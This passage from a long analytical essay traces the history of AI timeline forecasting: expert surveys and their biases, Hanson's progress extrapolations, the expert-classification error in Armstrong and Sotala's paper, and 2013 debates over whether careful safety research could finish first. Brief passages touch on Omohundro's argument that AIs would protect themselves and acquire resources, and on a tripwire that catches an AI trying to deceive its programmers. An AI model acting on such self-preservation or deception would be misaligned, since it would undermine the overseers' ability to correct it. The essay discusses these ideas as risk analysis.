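| AI@50 | 2006 | 123, rate unknown | Simulate every aspect of intelligence | – | After 2056 | – |
| Goertzel and colleagues, AGI-09 | 2009 | 21, rate unknown | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
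| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | 35, about 41% | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews | From 2011 | 19 full answers, rate unknown | Science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory of AI conference | November 2012 | 43 of 88, 49% | Most professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| The same: AGI conferences | December 2012 | 72 of 111, 65% | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
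| The same: Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of 250, 10% | Most professions | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The same: 100 most-cited AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100, 29% | Most professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| The same: all four groups | 2012–2013 | 170 of 549, 31% | Most professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates in the first two rows are middle answers to a question about when AI would arrive, with no probabilities attached. The figures for the most-cited authors are worth checking wherever they appear. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, for example, lists the dates for all groups combined in these authors' row, so their median is ten years too early.

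People from the AGI conferences strongly influenced the combined median of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 answers (42%), and their own median was also 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The average of the four medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047. Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as 2040 to 2050, which is fairer than 2040 alone.

Some respondents seem to have filled in the form carelessly. Before giving dates, respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to such an AI, and 17.8% of them, about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two said there would never be even a 10% chance of one, so the rest must have skipped the dates or contradicted themselves. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* includes a comment from an anonymous participant who claimed to have "no interest or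 opinion about the above questions".

### No disruption, and "never"

In all three surveys from 2011 onwards, respondents had to assume that no disaster would happen first. Müller and Bostrom asked them to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Sandberg and Bostrom ruled out a global catastrophe that halted progress, and Kruel also assumed "beneficial political and economic development".

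The condition makes the dates earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. Suppose there is a probability *q* of a disruption that prevents human-level AI from arriving by some date. Then

P(AI by that date) = (1 − *q*) × P(AI by that date, if there is no disruption).

If *q* is 20%, a 50% chance of AI by 2040 falls to 40%. The conditional date is more useful for planning safety research, though, because a catastrophe that stopped AI research would also remove the deadline.

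The condition also matters for the choice between research and slowing AI down, because the answers are best read as dates for a world in which AI research carries on, as the planners at MIRI expected. Nobody asked the experts when human-level AI would arrive if governments or researchers tried to hold it back. A respondent might have counted a treaty against AI as a "negative disruption" or might not have thought of one at all.

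Some respondents thought human-level AI might never arrive, and the surveyors mostly left them out of the medians. Among Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, seven answered "never" for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date. Counting "never" as later than any year would hardly change the 50% median. It would move the 90% median later than 2075, because the median would fall about 60% of the way through the answers that gave a year, instead of halfway. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise set aside five of their 35 respondents, two who thought human-level AI impossible and three who gave it an eventual chance of between 50% and 90%. The reported 90% dates in both surveys therefore overstate how sure the experts were that human-level AI would eventually arrive.

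### Enthusiasts and the most-cited researchers

In May 2013, Muehlhauser thought enthusiasts were over-represented in almost all the surveys he knew of. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers in particular to name early dates. People who think a goal is close are more likely to work on it, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had probably also thought harder than anyone else about what human-level AI would require.

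Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to participants at AGI conferences and to the 100 most-cited authors in AI, which gives some idea of the size of this selection bias. The most-cited authors were older, did mostly technical work, and had no particular reason to care about general AI. Yet their median date was only ten years later (2050, against 2040), and their 90% date only five years later. This counts somewhat against Shulman's remark, earlier in 2013, that expecting human-level AI before mid-century was common mainly in groups selected for their enthusiasm.

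The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen after machines reached human level than about when they would reach it. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. On average, the AGI group put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, at 24%. The most-cited authors put it at 8%, which is still high for such a catastrophe.

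Of the 100 authors, 71 did not answer. Their invitation came from Bostrom and Müller and mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so sceptics had an obvious reason to ignore it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people like Dreyfus were skewing the results by not responding. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to reply. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than was typical for that group, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a later median date than that group's. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected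 AI later, but three replies out of 28 are too few to settle the question. The true median for the most-cited authors could be much later than 2050.

### Five to ten per cent in twenty years

Hanson, the economist whose poll Shulman cited, had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and thought it better to ask people about the past. At a conference on probabilistic AI in August 2012, he guessed that over the previous twenty years the field had come 5–10% of the way from where it started to human abilities, without noticeable acceleration. A few others there who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Hanson concluded in *AI Progress Estimate* that, if other subfields were similar, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps "a great many centuries".

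The arithmetic is simple. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and carries on at the same speed, the time remaining is

20/*f* − 20 years.

This is 180 years for 10%, which gives a date of 2192, and 380 years for 5%, which gives 2392. Hanson's "at least a century" was therefore cautious.

He kept adding answers as he met people. In October 2012 Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy. In December Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation, also without acceleration. Shanahan was speaking at the AGI conference, whose participants Müller and Bostrom polled about ten days later. The participants' median date was 2040, but Shanahan's estimate, extrapolated at a constant rate, gives 2192. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but the gap of about 150 years is much larger than any gap between Müller and Bostrom's four groups.

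The answers also varied greatly by subfield. In October 2013 Wendy Hall gave less than 1% for computer-assisted training and Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint satisfaction problems had passed human level twenty years earlier. Extrapolating to human-level AI requires some rule for combining these answers, which can't be derived from Hanson's short list. He had also insisted on judging each subfield as researchers defined it twenty years before, to avoid picking successes in hindsight. This precaution is sensible, but it could miss progress from new areas.

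Readers of Hanson's post objected that machine learning was advancing quickly. If progress was speeding up, an average over the previous twenty years would understate the current pace. One reader suggested that some subfield is always advancing especially fast, and that such bursts might account for half of all progress. Hanson answered that he was reporting only on the subfield he knew best and would welcome comparable estimates from others. Shulman noted that nobody had yet given such estimates for the subfields making the most progress.

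The objection matters because even modest acceleration would make the extrapolated dates much too late. Suppose each twenty-year period covers twice as much ground as the one before. A field that had covered 10% of the distance by 2012 would then finish around 2060 instead of 2192, and one that had covered 5% would finish around 2080 instead of 2392. At that rate, the second decade of a researcher's twenty years would have brought about 1.4 times as much progress as the first, a difference that an expert relying on memory could easily miss. When AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2016, two-thirds of them reported acceleration, according to its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*.

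### Which results came first

The people who worked out the research-first strategy in 2011 and 2012 had little of this evidence. They could read Michie's poll, the headline result from Dartmouth, and the forecasts that Bainbridge and Klein had collected. The AGI-09 results appeared in a magazine in February 2010 and in a journal in January 2011, as *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Sandberg announced the results of FHI's poll in April 2011, in *When will we get our robot overlords?* Of these sources, only the AGI-09 and FHI polls had asked for probabilities. They had 56 respondents in total, and their audiences overlapped considerably.

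Those two polls gave median dates of 2040 and 2050, which supported the idea that AI might well be several decades away. They also put a 10% chance of it in the 2020s, within the working lives of everyone involved. The Dartmouth vote and, from August 2012, Hanson's estimate pointed to much later dates. A strategy written in 2012 could therefore have cited a poll for almost any answer from 2040 to "never".

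Kruel's interviews were under way at the time, and MIRI published their medians in May 2013. Müller and Bostrom polled their first two groups in the last weeks of 2012, just before MIRI turned to technical research, and the most-cited authors only in May 2013. Most readers learned of the results in 2014, from a short paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The best evidence that leading AI researchers outside the AGI community also expected human-level AI around mid-century therefore appeared after MIRI had committed to research, too late to shape the original plan.

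## What did studies of past AI predictions show?

When the Singularity Institute settled on its strategy, there were few surveys to consult, but people had been predicting AI in books, papers and interviews for sixty years, and some of their dates had already passed. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of the Institute concluded that these predictions were poor and that everyone should be far less certain about when AI would arrive. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but that finding came from a spreadsheet mistake.

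### Turning statements into dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from a literature search for the Singularity Institute. They defined "prediction" broadly enough to include philosophical arguments that computers could never think. Armstrong and Sotala could interpret 95 of these predictions as giving a date for human-level AI, which they defined as a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance".

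Very few of these people had stated a probability, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year:

- If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down.
- If a source collected several experts' opinions, he used the median expert's date.
- If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged, since the list had about as many of one as of the other.

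These rules can badly distort what a person meant. Yudkowsky's 2009 estimate of "one to ten decades" would become 2064, although he had said that the lower end was more likely. AI Impacts noted in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but could be given dates fifty years apart. Armstrong also had to decide whether a phrase like "during this century" was a range or a deadline.

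The resulting dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. Armstrong admitted in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had made one of those seven predictions himself, in 2007, for the year 2207. He counted it as a non-expert's prediction and no longer stood by it.

One clear pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. A cynical explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important, and will be near retirement before anyone can show the date was wrong.

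But a person can keep saying "twenty years" without any such motive. Suppose someone always thinks that AI has the same probability *p* of arriving in any given year. The median wait is twenty years if

(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 1/2,

which makes *p* about 3.4%. As long as this person's *p* stays the same, the median stays twenty years away. One could object that decades without success should lower *p*, but how much depends on what else has happened in the field. AI Impacts found weak evidence of a habit of predicting AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that a bias caused it.

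Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the magazine editor Kevin Kelly's 2007 name for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In an earlier calculation, posted with Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Sotala assumed that everyone lived to 80 and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 after it. AI Impacts later tested whether older forecasters expected AI sooner, as they should if people aimed for the end of their own lives. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time was almost zero (−0.017).

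### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts", and the two sets looked almost identical overall. Experts placed AI 16–25 years away in 21 of their predictions (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of theirs (39%). Armstrong and Sotala inferred that expertise added nothing to a forecast of AI.

Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Several columns recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and one of these, headed "expert authority", had 62 entries marked, the same as the number of supposed experts. A mark there appears to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on what experts said. Researchers who explained their reasoning could therefore count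 as non-experts. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on general AI, were in the non-expert group, while Brad Darrach, who had written about AI for *Life* magazine, was among the experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, so the column was still related to expertise, but it was too muddled to support a conclusion about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that people who gave reasons predicted much the same dates as people who didn't.

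The correction came late. Armstrong and Sotala had repeated the claim in a second paper in 2014, and the first public doubt may have come in 2015, when AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* said that errors in the analysis had put the finding in question. Anyone planning AI safety work in 2013 could have cited the study as a reason to ignore AI researchers' opinions about timelines, and would have had no easy way to learn of the errors.

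The other main results don't depend on who was an expert. The predictions still disagree by decades, and they still don't support the Maes-Garreau law. After Grace's discovery, Armstrong counted the predictions again using AI Impacts' division of the forecasters into four groups. The cluster still appeared, though more clearly in some groups than in others.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
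|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The first two columns of figures are Armstrong's and the last is AI Impacts'. The groups are tiny. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so one person among the "others" changes that group's percentage by more than twelve points. Even so, the table suggests the opposite of the original claim. Predictions did vary with who made them, and the people furthest from AI research gave by far the latest dates.

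### The corrected predictions

AI Impacts had cleaned up the list before making its comparison. It removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries collected in a biased way, and survey results that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as single predictions. It also added some missing predictions, and the final list had 65.

It then replaced Armstrong's single year with two, a year by which the predictor thought AI less likely than not and a year by which they thought it more likely than not. "There won't be AI by 2080" gives the first, "we'll have AI by 2060" gives the second, and "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both. The median was 2033 for the first kind of date and 2037 for the second.

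The 2037 figure is probably later than these people expected AI to arrive. Someone who expects AI by 2020 but is discussing 2060 will say that it will exist by 2060, and AI Impacts could only record the later year. Armstrong's rules gave a median of 2030 for both the old list and the new one.

Among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers expected AI 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did. Part of that gap probably comes from the same selection bias that affects polls of AGI researchers. But it could also reflect what AGI researchers had learned, so AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias. Müller and Bostrom's polls found a gap of only ten years between similar groups. Yudkowsky's median of 2035 was typical for an AGI researcher but early for other AI researchers.

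People who volunteered predictions also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys, by roughly a decade. The median in the AGI-09 survey was 2040, for example, compared with 2033 for AGI researchers' public statements. The gaps ranged from 23 years for Bainbridge's contributors to two years in the other direction. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and did not try to control for most other factors. Its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests one likely cause, which is that people tend to speak up when they think others don't share their view. A prediction that AI is far off also makes a dull article.

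Even the corrected list is far from a fair sample. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed by email. The searchers worked for MIRI, which had created the blog where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and Yudkowsky had been active on one of the mailing lists. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from other communities, such as machine learning, might have found quite different predictions.

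### Five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases to learn why predictions go wrong, which a list of dates can't show. They tried to judge each case as a careful reader would have at the time.

Armstrong and colleagues began with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Its organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. The organisers included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, who knew as much as anyone about what computers could do, and they had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Armstrong and colleagues thought a reader in 1955 would have had good reason to believe them. The prediction was badly wrong, perhaps because computers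 already did sums that only very able people could do, and nobody had yet discovered how much harder it was for a computer to parse an English sentence.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a 1965 report called *Alchemy and AI*. He had no background in computing, and his tone annoyed people who did. But he correctly foresaw that early successes would give way to disappointment and that ambiguity in language would be a serious obstacle. He went too far in thinking that digital computers might be close to their limits and that nothing could then be done directly to make them intelligent.

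Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made detailed predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge whether each had come true, allowing two extra years. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% rated a statement true or weakly true, 46% rated it false or weakly false, and the rest found it impossible to classify. Kurzweil's own reviews had scored him at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The researchers were impressed by the 42%, because many of the statements were specific, but much less impressed by how he scored himself. They concluded that his model of steady exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

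It's hard to say how good 42% is without knowing what a naive forecaster would have scored. Muehlhauser found the same problem in long-range forecasts on other subjects. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he reports that most had no baseline for comparison, that forecasters rarely stated their confidence, and that many forecasts were too vague to score.

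The remaining two cases included no dates. John Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument holds that a program could behave as if it understood Chinese without understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues drew from it the testable prediction that attempts to build AI by manipulating labelled symbols would fail, and judged that they had failed. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found this convincing as a warning of what could happen, but thought he needed further assumptions to show that it was likely.

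The paper concluded that the forecasters in all five cases had been overconfident. Five cases can't establish that forecasters generally are, particularly since predictions often become famous by being bold. The contrast between Dartmouth and Dreyfus is still useful, because the Dartmouth group had much better credentials and a reader who trusted credentials would have backed the wrong side.

### Forecasting without feedback

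Armstrong and Sotala had a second reason for expecting poor forecasts that didn't depend on their data. Psychologists such as James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had studied when experts' judgement can be trusted, and found that it depends heavily on the task. Experts do well on repeated, fairly predictable tasks that they can break into parts, and especially on tasks where they quickly find out whether they were right. Without that feedback, even very knowledgeable experts can't correct their bad habits.

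Predicting human-level AI meets almost none of those conditions. Its arrival is a one-time event, and someone who predicted in 2012 that it would come in 2050 might never learn whether they were right. The only condition clearly in the forecasters' favour was that everybody expected them to make mistakes.

How much this matters depends partly on what is still missing. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which is finishing a known kind of work, from "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can estimate how long grind will take fairly well, at least on projects they aren't running. Hilbert's guesses about mathematical proofs had shown that the timing of insight is much harder to predict, even in mathematics, where people know exactly what they are trying to prove. Forecasts based on the brain's processing power, like Moravec's, treat AI as pure grind, often without any argument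 that new ideas are unnecessary.

AI Impacts accepted the general point but cautioned that experts predict some things very well, including the outcomes of chemical reactions, and that it hadn't investigated how bad "poor" performance is in practice. Forecasts that are each off by decades may still be informative when taken together.

A lack of feedback also doesn't imply that experts will be too optimistic. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One did in 1997. According to MIRI, one participant named the right year, 13 named years from 1992 to 1995, 28 named years from 1998 to 2056, and one said "never". So 29 of the 43, or 67%, were too pessimistic, and 11 of them chose 2010 or later. The median answer was between 1998 and 2009.

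These people built chess programs that had been improving steadily for two decades. Kurzweil just extended the trend and got the date almost exactly right. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. Experts had therefore predicted the same event both too early and too late. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 also surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

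### Do early failures support late dates?

Many people concluded more simply that because AI researchers had promised too much before, the dates they were now predicting were probably too early. Muehlhauser had encountered this view often enough that he examined it for Open Philanthropy in 2016.

He found that the early optimism was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. But some of the most quoted examples are doubtful. *Life* reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Other experts had been cautious all along. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter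 than people were "a long way in the future", and the researchers in Michie's 1972 survey weren't especially optimistic either.

Optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect. Researchers who collected past predictions found only three published between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, commercial programs for narrow tasks. The field's reputation for repeated overoptimism about human-level AI therefore rests largely on one period and a fairly small number of people.

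Armstrong and Sotala had made a related argument from 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These predictions looked much like the full set, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that current predictions suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set, even if forecasting habits haven't changed. If the timelines look the same, newer predictions have probably become shorter.

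AI Impacts compared predictions directly and found that people writing before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times for AI. The only exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

There is a more basic problem with arguing from failure. Until AI arrives, a prediction can be proved too early but never too late. Let *T* be the year it arrives. Given what the forecasters had written, the 15 failures were certain for any *T* after 2012, so

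P(15 failures | *T* = 2030) = P(15 failures | *T* = 2130) = 1.

The failed predictions therefore make the forecasters less credible, but they can't make 2130 more likely relative to 2030. Someone who had been relying on those forecasters needs another source for a date. Similarly, in 1989 every failed prediction of a computer chess champion had been too early, yet the next big mistake was to expect one too late.

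Selection bias is a better argument for later dates. If optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and to publish their predictions, a reader should shift those predictions later. AI Impacts thought the correction might be as much as two decades for AGI researchers, and less than a decade for the tendency to publish early dates. That would move a prediction of 2035 to the 2050s or so, which doesn't support the view that AI is centuries away.

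When Armstrong posted the results on LessWrong in August 2012, readers disagreed about how to respond. One decided to ignore all such AI predictions as "pure noise" and to base no decisions on arguments about the singularity. This reader could think mainly of flying cars and the Second Coming as past predictions to compare them with. Another replied that people who distrust experts usually end up trusting their own guess, which is no better tested, and that the right response, as quoted under Armstrong's post, was "to broaden confidence intervals in both/all directions". Muehlhauser did this at MIRI the following year, with his limits of 30 and 100 years.

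A forecaster who becomes less certain about when AI will arrive, but keeps the same median, should give more probability to early arrival as well as late arrival. A forecaster in 2013 might have had a median of 2050, a wait of 37 years, and been about two-thirds sure that the true wait was within a factor of 1.5 of that, so that AI would arrive between about 2038 and 2068. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of AI by 2030 would be about 3%, and the chance of AI after 2100 would be about 2%. If the forecaster then read Armstrong and Sotala and widened the factor from 1.5 to 3, the chance of AI after 2100 would rise to about 22%, and the chance of AI by 2030, which would leave safety researchers at most seventeen years, would rise to about 24%.

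## How could a small research effort finish before a much larger one?

To judge whether its plan could work, the Singularity Institute needed to know when human-level AI would arrive, how much research Friendly AI would take, how many people would do it, and how much difference extra people would make. The Institute employed a handful of researchers, and its deadline depended on how quickly the rest of the world's AI researchers made progress. On LessWrong in January 2013, people at the Institute and their critics argued about whether a careful team could ever build AI first, and in June about whether a slower world economy would help.

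### Could the careful team be first?

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala wrote that the Institute planned to develop a perfect theory of friendliness and then use it to build a safe AGI before anyone else built any AGI. The Institute was ahead on the theory, because almost nobody else was working on it, but Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to be ahead in building anything. Existing attempts at general AI, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems that combined many techniques in ways their designers couldn't fully predict. A team willing to use whatever seemed to work would have "a decisive lead" over a team that had to derive its design from theory. Muehlhauser made a similar guess that October, in Open Philanthropy's transcript.

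People at the Institute had told Fox that they thought safety depended on basic decisions about a system's architecture, and that whoever got those decisions right would also learn how to build a general AI efficiently. They expected everyone else to follow misguided designs and succeed only once computers were powerful enough for something close to brute force.

Fox and Sotala doubted that a correct theory would save so much work. They compared it with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI's developers had built only toy versions, and any practical system would have to differ greatly from the mathematics. The same would be true of the Institute's design, and its proof of safety might contain a mistake. So even the Institute would need imperfect safeguards of the sort that suit messy systems.

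They therefore wanted someone to work on those safeguards as well. They imagined a choice between a 10% chance of achieving complete safety and a 40% chance of achieving a method that was itself only 40% safe. The probabilities of a good outcome are

0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16,

so the imperfect method does better. Fox and Sotala had made up these numbers to illustrate the point. They accepted that the Institute might still do best to specialise in theory, since people building AI systems were better placed to make those systems safe. They also accepted that pure theory could be the right choice, even with little chance of success, if an intelligence explosion was certain to follow soon after the first AGI. They just didn't think anyone knew that.

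Yudkowsky replied that they had misrepresented the Institute by suggesting that it aimed for perfect safety because it thought it had "lots of luxurious time to waste". He objected mainly to the 40% figure. He had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the true chance was zero.

His reason was that an AI which improves itself will change its own program many times. If each change has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the probability that the goals survive *n* changes is

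(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI making a billion changes to itself. Even if each change carried a risk of only one in 100 million, the AI's goals would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving them all. He thought programmers might avoid this problem because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment, which could allow methods whose risk of failure doesn't grow with each change. But someone content with a 40% chance of success would never examine the design closely enough to notice that the real chance was almost zero.

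That is a strong argument if the AI changes itself a billion times. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote on LessWrong, questioned that assumption in June. He suggested that an AI that knew it couldn't modify itself safely might instead design a completely new successor, pass on its values, and repeat this only a few times. With five successors and a 5% risk of losing the values at each step, the values would have a 77% chance of surviving, so an imperfect method of preserving them would be well worth having.

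Yudkowsky saw some use for imperfect safeguards. For example, a tripwire might detect an AI starting to look for ways to deceive its programmers and warn them in time to abandon the whole approach. He thought it would be suicidal to fix the symptom and carry on.

None of this explains how the careful team would finish first. If Yudkowsky was right that weaker standards of safety were worthless, his team had more work to do than Fox and Sotala supposed, and its rivals were still just as far ahead. His team could finish first only if having the right theory saved it a great deal of work or if it had a lot more time.

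### Steps that researchers must take in order

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, published on 12 June 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and suspected that economic growth would favor unfriendly AI. He had grown up believing that growth was one of the best things that could happen to people, and he still thought so if technology was going to keep progressing steadily.

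The argument depends on serial depth, the number of research steps that people must take one after another. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared such work to building a skyscraper, where nobody can start on the second storey until the first is standing. More builders can speed up each storey somewhat, but they can't build all the storeys at once.

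Yudkowsky thought serial depth was the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI. Researchers needed a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without its goals changing, and he expected this to take a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last. He also worried, though less, about how to give the AI the right goals to begin with. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to build from pieces that different people had developed separately, and it would probably also gain more from cheap computing power.

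Suppose that capabilities research will take 40 years with its present workforce, and that the work can be divided perfectly among extra people. Suppose also that safety research contains a chain of steps that takes 25 years however many people work on it. Safety research then finishes 15 years before capabilities research. If faster economic growth doubles the workforce in both fields, capabilities research takes 20 years, but safety research still takes 25 and finishes five years too late.

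Yudkowsky anticipated the replies that a richer world would have more money for Friendly AI, more brilliant people to work on it, and perhaps earlier technology for making people more intelligent. He answered that AI research in general would also have more money and more brilliant people, and could make better use of them.

Even here, where he most clearly wanted a later deadline, he asked only whether a good person should take or avoid small opportunities to help economic growth. He did not propose slowing the world economy, and he added in a note that such attempts would probably have very little effect and that many would be risky. He had some opportunities to help growth himself. He had been thinking of publishing ideas for making countries richer, such as a nationwide system of driverless electric cars, but he felt inhibited about promoting something that might make everyone worse off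 if it succeeded.

The link between growth and AI is also loose. One reader pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence could outweigh growth. A cold war between China and the United States, for instance, would make both countries poorer but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research's share of the economy was that small.

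### Does safety research really have more serial depth?

Yudkowsky judged that the two kinds of research differed in this way but did not measure the difference, and some people who took the risk seriously disagreed with him. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks naturally serial, and that new areas of mathematics had grown quickly as a result. He thought extra researchers on Friendly AI would be only slightly less effective than Yudkowsky's argument implied.

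Another reader thought growth should make research less parallel. If everyone gets more done in a working life, one person can complete a sequence of steps that would otherwise have passed through several people, each starting with little knowledge of what came before. This depends on growth making researchers more productive, whereas Yudkowsky mostly thought of growth as adding more researchers.

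Dai agreed that slower growth was probably good, but he disagreed about the bottleneck. He thought giving an AI the right values would be harder than keeping its goals stable. He saw the values problem as more philosophical, and he thought humanity could eventually recruit plenty of technical talent but had much less philosophical talent in reserve. If he was right, the bottleneck is partly a shortage of suitable people, and more time helps only if someone finds or trains them.

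Ord included serial depth among the reasons for starting research early, but said he was least certain of it. He thought it clearly made no sense to save all the research for the final year. But the examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years might be enough, far less than the decades Yudkowsky had in mind.

Later writers didn't add much evidence. In *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* (2020), someone who had heard Yudkowsky make the claim several times asked where to find an article about it. Another person pointed to the 2013 post and mentioned an interview in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano appeared to reject the idea.

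Capabilities research also has steps that must be done one after another. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell points out that many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each experiment finish sooner. Researchers also duplicate each other's work unless someone coordinates them. Trammell writes that AI research's ability to use ever more researchers at once has "barely been studied".

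He also suspects that a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. That would be encouraging for a field as small as AI safety was in 2013, because its first few dozen recruits would probably have had plenty of separate problems to choose from. The need to do some work in sequence would matter more if the field tried to grow very quickly near the end.

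### A field ten times larger

In a comment on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Dai argued for slower growth without relying on serial depth. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and people do 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 units and people do 1 a year.

With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives after 100 years. If the economy grows by 5% a year, and both kinds of work grow with it, unfriendly AI arrives after about 35 years by Dai's estimate, or closer to 37 with yearly compounding. Slower growth therefore leaves many more years in which something could change the situation. Dai accepted that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but didn't think this would make up for the lost time.

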